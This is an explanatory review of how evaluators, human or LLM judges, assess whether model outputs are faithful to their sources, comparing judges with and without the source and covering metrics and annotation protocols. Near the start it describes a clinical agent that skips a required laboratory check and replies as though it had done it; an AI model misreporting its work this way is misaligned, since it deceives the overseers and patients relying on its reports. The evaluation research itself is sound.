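# Evaluator access to a model's context and judgments of faithfulness

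## What the evaluator sees and what faithfulness means

In language model evaluation, an output is faithful if the material the model worked from supports it. To check this, an evaluator, whether a person or another language model, needs both the output and the material, but often has only the output.

Many systems built on language models draw on information beyond what the model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. In summarisation, the model receives a document and returns a few sentences, usually for someone who does not want to read the whole document. A tool-using agent repeatedly queries a database or runs a command, reads the result and picks the next step, then reports what it did. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*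 (Ghafouri, 2026) studies agents that look up laboratory results and place medication orders in electronic health records. Such an agent can skip a required laboratory check, place the order anyway, and give exactly the reply it would have given after doing the check.

A model's context is all the material it receives when it produces an output, including documents, tool outputs, instructions and earlier conversation. The source is the part of the context that the output should be based on. People routinely judge outputs without seeing either. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that ChatGPT users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without seeing the web pages ChatGPT read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy lets the company train on those ratings.

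### Faithful and factual

An output is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test support by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where s is a sentence and P is a source passage. They deliberately leave out whether P itself is right, which requires a separate check of the source's quality.

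A system's output can be faithful, factual, both, or neither. Rashkin and colleagues give an example that is both. A passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of the album "Wonderwall Music" (November 1968), and a system concludes that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The passage doesn't state his age, but the age follows from the two dates, so the passage supports the conclusion.

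An answer can be faithful to its context but false. FaithEval tests for this by deliberately giving models flawed passages. As *aiXamine* (2025) describes it, one kind of passage contradicts common knowledge, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic. A model passes if it answers that wood is magnetic. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often fail here by relying on common knowledge instead of the passage.

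The year "2016" in a news summary is the standard case of a true detail without support. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had models summarise a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One summary dated the election to 2016. That was the right year, and the article did not mention it. (The same summary got the candidate's name wrong.)

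*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's summary of a news story about a title fight to illustrate a sentence that contradicts its source. The story said that Jose Aldo was making the eighth defence of his featherweight belt, against Conor McGregor. The summary called it McGregor's eighth defence, although McGregor was the challenger.

Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported detail is an error. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) count it as one in *RAGTruth*, a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which human annotators marked the errors. If a response says that a restaurant accepts credit cards and the source never mentions it, that counts as an error even if the restaurant does accept them. Niu, Wu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. A separate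 tag marks these cases for anyone who prefers the laxer rule. Maynez and colleagues favored the laxer rule, arguing that background knowledge can improve a summary, yet in their own data over 90% of the material that models had added from outside the article was wrong. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in summaries was true. Both findings concern obsolete systems, so neither is strong evidence of the rate in current models.

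Whether a source supports a summary can also depend on what the reader knows. Ding and colleagues give the example of a source reporting that in 1963 Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and a summary saying that he won the Masters. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will consider the summary fully supported, while others will think the win was invented. The paper gives a separate label to sentences that follow from the source only when combined with outside knowledge, and about 9% of the sentences in its collection received that label.

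Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that disputes like these come from unstated choices. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation may call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering may not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which authority takes precedence in a conflict. For faithfulness, the source (here the prompt) takes precedence, so the reply about Holmes is unfaithful.

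"Faithfulness" also refers to a different question, whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the reasoning that produced its answer. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call this process faithfulness in *GRACE*.

### Five views

Relative to what the model had in front of it, an evaluator can be in one of five positions.

- It can see less. A blind evaluator gets the output, and sometimes the question, but not the source. There are degrees of this with agents. Ghafouri's most restricted view has only the task and the final answer, and fuller ones add the agent's tool calls, then the responses from the records system, then the agent's written reasoning.
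- It can see the same. Niu and colleagues put the model's context and six models' responses on a single page for their annotators. An evaluator who has the source as well as the output is an informed evaluator.
- It can see more. Ding and colleagues' annotators had the source document and could also search the web, and they had to cite a page whenever they relied on outside knowledge.
- It can see something different. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model acting as judge rates an answer either from its own knowledge or with the help of web search results, and neither need match what the answering model read. A reference answer, meaning a known acceptable output for the same task, is also different material.
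- It can see a selection from the source, chosen for its bearing on the claims under review. One example is the handful of source sentences closest in meaning to each claim.

An evaluator who sees material the model didn't have can end up judging whether a claim is true, rather than whether the model's source supported it, without noticing the change. Search results may show that the claim is true, but the evaluator needs the source to judge whether it supported the claim.

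### Why the output alone cannot settle the matter

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) builds its argument on one RAGTruth item. A user asked what it costs, on average, to add a second floor to a house. The assistant's search returned three passages, and its cautious reply was that they gave no way to determine the cost. An LLM judge (a language model that evaluates another model's output) checked the reply without the passages in three independent runs and found nothing wrong each time. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because the first passage put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $400 to $500. Human annotators had also marked the reply as contradicting its source. The mistake is common enough that Pham and colleagues have a category for it, "Evidence Neglect", which includes claims that information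 is missing when it is present.

The same answer would have been correct if the search had returned three passages with no prices in them.

Kumar and colleagues state the general point formally. Let y be the output and w the source, and let a(y, w) record whether y is acceptable given w. Suppose there are two possible sources, w and w′, such that a(y, w) is "acceptable" and a(y, w′) is "not acceptable". An evaluator who sees only y has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

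Guessing does not solve this problem. If the evaluator flags y with probability q, it raises a false alarm with probability q when the source is w and misses a real error with probability 1 − q when the source is w′. These error rates add up to 1 for any q, so making the evaluator more lenient or more suspicious lowers one only by raising the other. A more capable evaluator does no better on this pair because its input is identical in both cases. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its origin.

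The argument extends to any restricted view. Ghafouri applies it to an agent's whole run. If a fault doesn't change what the judge sees, the judge will on average flag the faulty run exactly as often as the clean one. The skipped laboratory check is such a fault for a judge that reads only the final reply. Ghafouri and *trajectory-judge* (2026) therefore both score judges by paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs the faulty ones came from.

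The evaluator doesn't necessarily need the entire source. Kumar and colleagues require only that the evaluator's view distinguish any two sources that call for different verdicts on some output, so sources that always get the same verdict can look alike. How much the evaluator needs to see depends on the claim. A single sentence containing a price refutes "the cost cannot be determined", but confirming that claim would require all three passages.

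The argument also covers only one output and two sources, and it does not address how often such pairs occur among real outputs. Some errors are visible in the text itself, such as when an answer contradicts its own earlier sentence. A blind evaluator can therefore do better than chance across a large set of outputs, although Kumar and colleagues measured only a small margin on one large set of claims.

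The other aid available to a blind evaluator is background knowledge, which adds to the information in the output. Lang and colleagues include in their mathematics the belief such an evaluator forms about what happened. Background knowledge helps the evaluator judge whether an output is factual, which helps in judging faithfulness only when the two coincide, as with George Harrison's age or McGregor's title. When they differ, an evaluator who relies on general knowledge will reject "wood is magnetic", which was faithful, and accept "2016", which was not. In the second-floor case, familiarity with building costs might raise a suspicion, but it cannot reveal whether the passages contained a price.

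An evaluator's own knowledge can affect its judgments even when it has a text to judge by. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues told thirteen LLM judges to grade answers strictly against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Half the answers matched the reference and half did not, so random guessing would score 50%. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost vanished when the wrong reference agreed with what the judge already believed, which suggests that the judges' own knowledge caused it, rather than trouble following instructions. Random swaps are a harsh test because some of the resulting references are absurd, and GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same questions. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may grow with stronger models, but it infers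 this from how GPT-5.2 handles conflicts between its memory and a text. GPT-5's results as an actual judge give some reason to doubt that inference.

### Recall, false positives, balanced accuracy and kappa

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error, and an evaluator flags 15 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 sound answers.

Recall is the share of real errors that the evaluator flags, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A false positive is sound content that the evaluator flags as an error. There are 16 here, so the false-positive rate is 16 out of 80, or 0.20. Some studies instead count false positives per sound answer, because a judge can raise several complaints about one text. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 out of 31, or about 0.48.

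Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, which here is (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775. Chance performance is 0.5. An evaluator that flags everything scores 0.5 despite perfect recall, as does one that flags nothing, despite being right about 80 of the 100 answers. Any blind evaluator also scores 0.5 on the matched pair of second-floor cases, for every value of q.

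Recall, the share of unfaithful sentences that a detector catches, can be badly misleading on its own. Among the detectors that Ding and colleagues tested, ReDeEP caught 66.7% of unfaithful sentences, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 caught 21.3%. Yet DeepSeek-V3 had the higher balanced accuracy, 60.4% against 57.1%. These figures imply that ReDeEP also flagged about half of the faithful sentences, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged almost none of them.

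Kappa measures how often two annotators give the same label, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 sentences and have 5 of those in common. They agree on 90 sentences, so p is 0.90. If each had flagged a tenth of the sentences at random, they would agree on 82 on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so c is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

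Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. Kumar and colleagues had two language models independently decide whether a judge's review had located a known error. The models agreed on 92% of reviews by blind judges, with a kappa of 0.83, and on 96% of reviews by informed judges, but with a kappa of only 0.77. Both models had said "yes" to about 91% of the informed reviews, so chance alone would have produced roughly 84% agreement.

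Evaluators who all lack the source can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a high kappa does not show that the labels are correct. Similarly, the blind judge in the second-floor case gave the same wrong verdict three times.

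## Judging without the source

The second-floor case shows that an evaluator without the source must sometimes be wrong, but not how much the source matters across ordinary outputs. Kumar and colleagues measured this by giving the same LLM judge the same outputs twice, once without the source and once with it. They kept the instructions, sampling settings and scoring identical. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts should therefore come from the source or from random variation, which they reduced by sampling each verdict three times and pooling the results.

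The study used seven public datasets. RAGTruth, HaluEval and LLM-AggreFact contain answers, summaries or claims with the relevant documents, and FRANK contains news summaries with their articles. WMT-MQM contains translations, for which the source is the original sentence. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions about things like length and format, and GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems. On IFEval and GSM8K the task is the source, so the blind judge saw a response without knowing what the user had asked, which is harsher than normal practice. On the other datasets the blind judge was fairly well equipped, with a list of the kinds of error to look for and, on HaluEval, the user's question or the earlier dialogue.

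The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the most important comparisons.

### How much the source adds

The cleanest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues drew 100 claims from each dataset, half of them supported, and asked all three judges for verdicts. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document helped on all eleven datasets, though the gain varied widely elsewhere.

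| Dataset | Balanced accuracy without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (three judges) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| FRANK, news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| HaluEval, summarisation | 0.689 | 0.700 |

On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the exact words they objected to. The dataset's own scoring method compares those quotations, character by character, with the text that annotators marked as wrong. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a judge needs both to score well. Blind judges scored between 0.185 and 0.217, and informed judges between 0.336 and 0.476. All the scores are low, probably because every judge quoted far too much. In answers with no errors, the blind judges objected to 73–80% of the text, and the informed judges to 25–57%.

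Paying for a better judge made little difference. Opus 4.8 costs about 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash per input token and 10 times as much per output token. Yet on LLM-AggreFact, the scores of judges without the source differed by at most 0.022, and the best of them scored 0.188 below the worst judge with the source. On RAGTruth, Opus 4.8 without the source scored 0.119 below the worst judge with it.

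A more expensive judge reads more closely and draws on wider knowledge. Suppose an article reports eleven injuries in a train crash, and the judge sees only a summary that gives the number as twelve. Twelve is plausible and nothing else in the summary conflicts with it, so closer reading won't reveal the error. Wider knowledge helps only if the judge happens to have learned about that crash.

This doesn't rule out a much better blind judge. Kumar and colleagues call the result a plateau over a narrow range of judges. Two of their three judges are in the same tier, they abandoned a fourth because of its cost, and models stronger than Opus 4.8 now exist.

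They also tested a much smaller instrument that cannot write text. Its entailment model only estimates whether one statement follows from another, and a program combines these estimates into a graph linking each claim to the evidence. With the source, this instrument found 92.7% of the marked errors in 390 RAGTruth answers and raised a quarter fewer false positives than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found 91.5% with the source. Without the source, the instrument labelled every claim unsupported. The choice of judge still matters for some tasks. When summaries paraphrased their sources heavily, the small instrument flagged 96% of the bad ones and 92% of the good ones, so it was useless for that task.

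### Missed errors and false accusations

A judge that cannot check a claim still has to return a verdict. It can accept the claim and miss an error, as the blind judge did with the cost of a second floor, or it can object to a claim that the source supports.

FRANK shows how bad the second failure can get. Of 632 sentences from news summaries, 320 contained an error. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones. Its precision was 0.544, compared with 0.506 for flagging every sentence. With the article, the judge flagged only 31% of the sound sentences, and its precision rose to 0.739. Recall fell from 93% to about 84%, so recall alone would suggest that the article made the judge worse.

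On LLM-AggreFact, giving the judge the document reduced both kinds of mistake. The judge wrongly rejected 15% of supported claims, down from 43% without the document. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that it caught 70–74% of unsupported claims, up from 56–60%.

False accusations also waste the time of whoever reviews the flags, and a system that revises its answer in response to them can spoil text that was correct.

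How much a judge misses without the source depends on the kind of error. A judge can spot a clumsy phrase by reading only the translation, but may need the original to spot a mistranslated word. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 error categories from four of the datasets by how much of the evidence lay outside the output. Access to the source raised recall by 0.21 on average when all the evidence lay outside the output, and lowered it by 0.10 when all the evidence was in the output.

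The rank correlation between the coding and the gain was 0.65, but this depends partly on two sets of translations from English, where the judge did 7 to 11 points worse with the original sentence than without it. The authors suspect that the original drew the judge's attention to meaning in a language it reads less well. Without those two sets, the correlation is 0.58, just under the threshold of 0.6 they had set.

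Omissions may be especially hard to see, since an incomplete list can look complete to someone who doesn't know what else belongs on it. The blind judge found 53% of the errors in answers to RAGTruth questions that call for a complete list, compared with 71% for questions that call for any one acceptable answer. The source also helped more with the complete-list questions, although the difference in gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

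#### Looking for self-contradiction

A judge that can't see the source could instead check whether an answer contradicts itself. Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to their blind judge and ran it on 400 RAGTruth answers. False positives fell by about two-thirds, from 12.4 to 4.3 per sound answer, but recall fell by more than half, from 0.648 to 0.299. The original false-positive figure is so high partly because they counted any complaint raised in at least one of three samples.

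Without the source, an evaluator can check whether an answer is consistent with itself, but unfaithful answers usually are. A summary that wrongly reports twelve injuries will pass this check as long as it says twelve throughout.

### Where the source added little

Access to the source raised the judge's balanced accuracy by only 0.025 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.011 on its summaries. Even with the source, the judge scored only 0.639 and 0.700 respectively, so the gains were small because it used the evidence poorly, not because it was already judging well without it. The paper attributes this to the length of the material.

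One attempted fix for the summaries was to ask the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict. Accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. A faithful restatement can still omit the detail on which a verdict depends, which may have happened here. Putting a document in a judge's prompt does not guarantee that the judge will check the output against it.

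### How firm these results are

All three authors work for a company, Hosho, and no person checked the scoring decisions.

The study's most striking result is also its weakest, because it depends on how the judge's complaints are matched to the marked errors. In 400 RAGTruth answers containing 562 marked errors, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91%. A small language model decided whether each free-text complaint referred to a particular marked error. Under a stricter rule, which credits a complaint only if the words it quotes overlap with the marked error, the gain disappears, and the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it.

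Neither rule is satisfactory. The strict one gives a high score to a judge that quotes nearly everything, since its quotes will overlap with most errors without identifying what is wrong. The generous one relies on a model to decide whether a vague complaint is close enough. When Kumar and colleagues paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, the matching model accepted only 3 of 300 pairs, so it does not accept complaints indiscriminately. But they could not rule out that it favors the informed judge.

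The LLM-AggreFact and F1 results avoid this problem because they use the datasets' own labels and scoring, and they are the best evidence that the gap is real. The FRANK results depend on the matching model, but an earlier run under the strict rule gave similar balanced accuracies, 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

The 83 testable clauses, each with a numerical threshold, were written down before the experiments they concerned. This guards against choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, but the record was kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers have to take the dates on trust. Some of the data also predate the clauses, including the RAGTruth recall gain and the early FRANK run.

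Only 32 of the 83 clauses met their criteria. Two were never tested, and 50 of the remaining 81 went in the predicted direction. The authors used cybernetics, the theory of control and regulation, as their framework, and most of the quantitative predictions they derived from it failed. The basic contrast between blind and informed judges mostly held up. To their credit, the authors list every failure. It makes sense to rely on their direct measurements and set the theory aside.

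### Background knowledge as a substitute

A judge that already knows the facts might not need the source. Having a model answer the questions from memory gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. Kumar and colleagues did this with 500 HaluEval questions. Without supporting text, Haiku 4.5, which was also one of their judges, answered 44.6% correctly, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.6% correctly. With the relevant text, they scored 94.8% and 92.6%.

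So Haiku could have answered fewer than half of these questions itself. Because recognising a wrong answer is often easier than producing the right one, it could probably have judged more answers than that correctly. But these are general-knowledge questions, and a model is far less likely to know what is in a customer's file or this morning's news.

Background knowledge can also make a judge less accurate. When a blind judge on HaluEval was shown only the answer, without the question, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, though the researchers had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers with the question and 20% without it, close to the 15% it flagged when it had the supporting text. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to work out its own answer, which it then treated as correct. That would fit what Lee and colleagues found, that judges hold on to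 their own beliefs even when told to grade against a reference. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

The judge with the question scored about 0.645, so the judge with only the answer must have scored higher, oddly, at roughly 0.79. Knowledge of the world is unlikely to explain this, because that judge didn't know what the user had asked. More likely, the wrong answers in HaluEval are worded in a recognisable way. A blind judge's high score may therefore reflect how a benchmark's makers produced its errors, and it may not carry over to errors in ordinary use.

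Asking a blind judge to reconstruct the missing source does not help either. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the same instruction to restate the source first lowered the blind judge's recall on HaluEval's summaries from 0.83 to 0.65. The judge seems to have generated a plausible source and then rated the summary as consistent with it.

#### Asking the model again

There is little independent evidence on how much access to the source helps a judge. Kumar and colleagues cite two earlier papers, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) and *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024). Both compared judges with and without the underlying article on a single reading-comprehension task, in which other models argued for an answer in front of the judge.

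Other researchers drop the judge and look for signs that the answering model was unsure. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) tested thirteen such methods on seven datasets. The best known, semantic entropy, involves giving the model the same prompt several times (ten in most of the paper's tests), grouping the answers by meaning, and computing −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and about 0.61, using natural logarithms, if seven mean one thing and three mean another.

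A model that is consistently wrong therefore looks the same as one that is consistently right. Such consistent errors are common. Among prompts that led to hallucinations, the sampled answers all agreed in anywhere from 39% of cases, on a set of ambiguous questions, to 99%, on summaries of financial texts.

The probabilities that the model assigned to its own words help with some of these cases. But in 21% to 56% of the cases, depending on the dataset, the model was more confident than it typically was when it was right.

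Pawar and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer, where 0.5 is chance. For answers from GPT-5.4, the best method on each dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.81. These figures overstate performance because they come from picking the best of thirteen methods after seeing the results, and no single method was best on every dataset.

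These methods also have an advantage over a blind judge. The model generates each new sample from the original prompt, including any documents in it, so the samples can reveal some information about the source. In the second-floor case, for example, one of ten new answers might have quoted the price per square foot, and its disagreement with the others would have been a warning. But if all ten had repeated that the cost could not be determined, semantic entropy would have detected nothing.

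### Human readers without a source

People who read a chatbot's answer, like a blind judge, usually don't see its source. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a 2026 experiment by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so users may have noticed the eloquent chatbot's mistakes but still rated the two equally, marking it down for the mistakes and up by the same amount for its prose. Even then, anyone relying on the ratings could not have told which chatbot was wrong.

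This experiment concerns factual accuracy, and unfaithful statements should be at least as hard for such readers to spot.

A conversational manner has a similar effect. Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the conversational style weakened people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment. The researchers also tested a verification website and concluded that such tools can make users more sceptical.

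More scepticism helps only if it falls mainly on the wrong answers. The blind judge on FRANK was extremely sceptical but barely better than chance. The results of *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) are somewhat more encouraging. In this experiment, 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine text, text with a minor hallucination and text with a major one, and some of them first read a warning that language models hallucinate. The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucinated text and had no significant effect on ratings of genuine text.

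A general warning contains no information about any particular text, so it must have led participants to use some ability they already had to tell the texts apart. The hallucinations in this experiment must therefore have differed from the genuine text in ways that at least some readers could notice.

People and LLM judges tend to err in opposite directions in these studies. Readers are too accepting of fluent errors, and annotators who judge a reply without the earlier conversation also tend to rate it favorably, while the LLM judges objected to most of the sound text in FRANK and RAGTruth. The instructions may explain much of the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their judges a list of error types and asked them to find errors, whereas someone chatting with an assistant usually just wants an answer.

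## How people annotate with the source in front of them

A rater who has the source open can check an output against it instead of judging how plausible the output sounds. The rater works out what the output means, splits it into claims, finds the part of the source that bears on each claim, and decides whether that part supports it.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. In the source text, Philips sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon and came under investigation. After a month, the police concluded that Philips could continue operating without restrictions. In the summary, Amazon is the company under investigation, the sales are a record, and after a month the police order the company to stop operating. A rater who splits the summary into claims gets four, about the record, the company, the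 month and the order, and the source supports only the one about the month.

It is difficult to split a text into claims that isolate each error. A rater who rejects the claim "the police ordered Amazon to cease operations" hasn't recorded whether the mistake is in the company, the order or both. Highlighting the faulty words leaves similar ambiguity, and two raters may highlight different words for the same error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore ask for a written description of each error.

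### The two stages of AIS

Rashkin and colleagues turned these steps into a protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which later attribution benchmarks build on. Raters first see the output without the source and say whether they can interpret all the information in it. If they can, a second screen adds the source, and they judge whether it fully supports all of that information.

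In conversational tasks, the first screen also shows the user's question and the earlier turns, because many replies mean little without them. The rater can check "He was 25 years old" only after learning that "he" is George Harrison and that the question concerned the release of "Wonderwall Music". The rater then applies the "According to P" test to what Rashkin and colleagues call an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the reply's meaning but can be understood without the conversation. The rater can use earlier turns to identify "he", but the evidence for his age has to come from the source.

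Hiding the source at first keeps raters strict. People tend to forgive a vague reply, especially when they can fill its gaps from a document beside it, and Rashkin and colleagues found that separating the two stages was crucial. The second stage, once raters can see the source, is also strict. An output fails if it contains even one unsupported detail, uses misleading wording, or omits important context.

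Nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rated the items, with five judging each one. In a pilot round they had to justify every rating in writing, and the researchers used the justifications to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. The labels pass a basic sanity check, since raters found 87–88% of the interpretable answers attributable when the models had received the document, but only 22–25% when comparable models had answered without it.

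The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. The experts were two of the researchers, who labelled 50 items from each of two tasks and settled their differences by discussion.

| Task | Is the output interpretable? | Does the source support it? | Support, raters against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational answers (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Conversational answers (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | not measured |
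| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 | not measured |

Raters agreed fairly well on support for every kind of text, but least for news summaries. News summaries also took the longest to rate, at 264 seconds each by the end of the project, compared with 73 seconds for a conversational answer. Rashkin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the rater has to read.

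Raters agreed with one another more than with the experts. On whether a news summary was interpretable, raters and experts agreed no more often than by chance (alpha of −0.04). Where they differed, the raters were usually more lenient, though their leniency was sometimes justified. Asked about a charity that John Mayer works for, one system named the Back to You fund. The raters accepted this, but the experts objected that the document's sentence about the fund uses only the name "mayer", which might refer to somebody else. In the next sentence, the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items", so the experts seem too strict here.

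#### An earlier version of the staged questions

Annotation in stages predates AIS. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) first showed workers a single summary sentence and asked whether it was meaningful or nonsensical, and then whether a meaningful sentence had minor grammatical problems. Workers compared the sentence with the source only after this step. If they called it unfaithful, they also said whether its information was absent from the source or contradicted it. The task was split into stages because workers in a pilot could not agree about incoherent sentences, such as one reporting that "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3".

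Both protocols filter the output before annotators judge whether the source supports it. FEQA's opening questions remove gibberish. The first stage of AIS also removes fluent sentences whose references are unclear, so annotators need to see the conversation at that stage.

Workers still did not agree much on the sentences that remained after the gibberish was removed. Durmus and colleagues report the average share of workers who sided with the majority on each sentence. For models trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, which copied heavily, the share was 76–77% for three models and 95% for the fourth. For models trained to compress BBC articles into one freshly worded sentence, it was only 70–72%. If five workers judged each sentence, as in the first stage, coin flips would have given about 69%, because at least three of five coins always land on the same side. The models are obsolete, but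 summaries are still often heavily paraphrased, which seems to make support hard to judge even with the article open.

### Claims that rest on outside knowledge

AIS relies on an imaginary "generic hearer", but actual raters differ in what they know. Rashkin and colleagues give an example where raters could reasonably disagree. A source lists the running times of "The Fellowship of the Ring", "The Two Towers" and "The Return of the King" as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model says that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

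The label scheme of Ding and colleagues records such cases instead of forcing them into "faithful" or "unfaithful".

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| No-Fact | The sentence makes no factual claim |
| Explicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence and states an equivalent of everything in it |
| Implicitly-Supported | The document implies the sentence but leaves part of it unstated |
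| Out-Dependent | The document implies the sentence only with the help of outside knowledge |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false |
| Fabricated | The document neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, and outside knowledge doesn't close the gap |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence lead to different labels |

Annotators follow a decision tree. They ask whether the sentence contains a fact, then whether the document supports it, and search the web only if the document does not. They label the earlier Jack Nicklaus sentence, which reports a green jacket as a Masters win, Out-Dependent. Some sentences are ambiguous. A chemical plant, according to one summary, moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports 2007 as the date of the protests but not of the move, and the sentence can be read either way.

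Taken literally, the Out-Dependent label applies not only to the green jacket but also to the correct year "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, because outside knowledge implies the year without the article. The label therefore includes both sentences for which the document supplies most of the evidence and true additions for which it supplies none. Anyone who wants to accept only the first kind still has to separate the two.

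The scheme exposes judgments that earlier annotators made without noticing. Its documents came from an older benchmark, FaithBench. In one example, the source described the current year as the 46th of the Booker Prize. The summary dated the shortlist to 2014, and every FaithBench annotator called it consistent. Ding and colleagues relabelled it Out-Dependent because the reader has to know when the prize began to get 2014 from the source.

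Two graduate students with publications on trustworthy AI did the labelling, after a training phase and a quiz on hard cases. They observed, without timing it, that finding the evidence took longer than any other part of the work, so their annotation tool highlighted passages likely to be relevant. A second annotator reviewed the labels, and the annotators then rechecked sentences where any of five language models disagreed with their labels, except those already marked Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Because of these reviews, agreement on the final labels would not show how often two readers working alone would choose the same label.

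### One label for a whole summary

Many datasets give each summary a single label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". In principle, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, as in AIS. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters instead accept a summary when most of it is right.

To test this, they had five language models label each sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The strict rule corresponds to the minimum of these labels, while a rater who gives partial credit produces a score closer to their mean. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. They then measured whether the minimum or the mean correlated better with the dataset's own label across four collections of summaries.

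| Collection | Judges for which the mean correlated better | "Faithful" summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that an annotator confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The differences in correlation were often small. For Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges, the correlation on AggreFact-Other was 0.19 for the minimum and 0.24 for the mean. But a small difference doesn't rule out a large bias. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation on AggreFact-CNN was only 0.03 higher for the mean than for the minimum, even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

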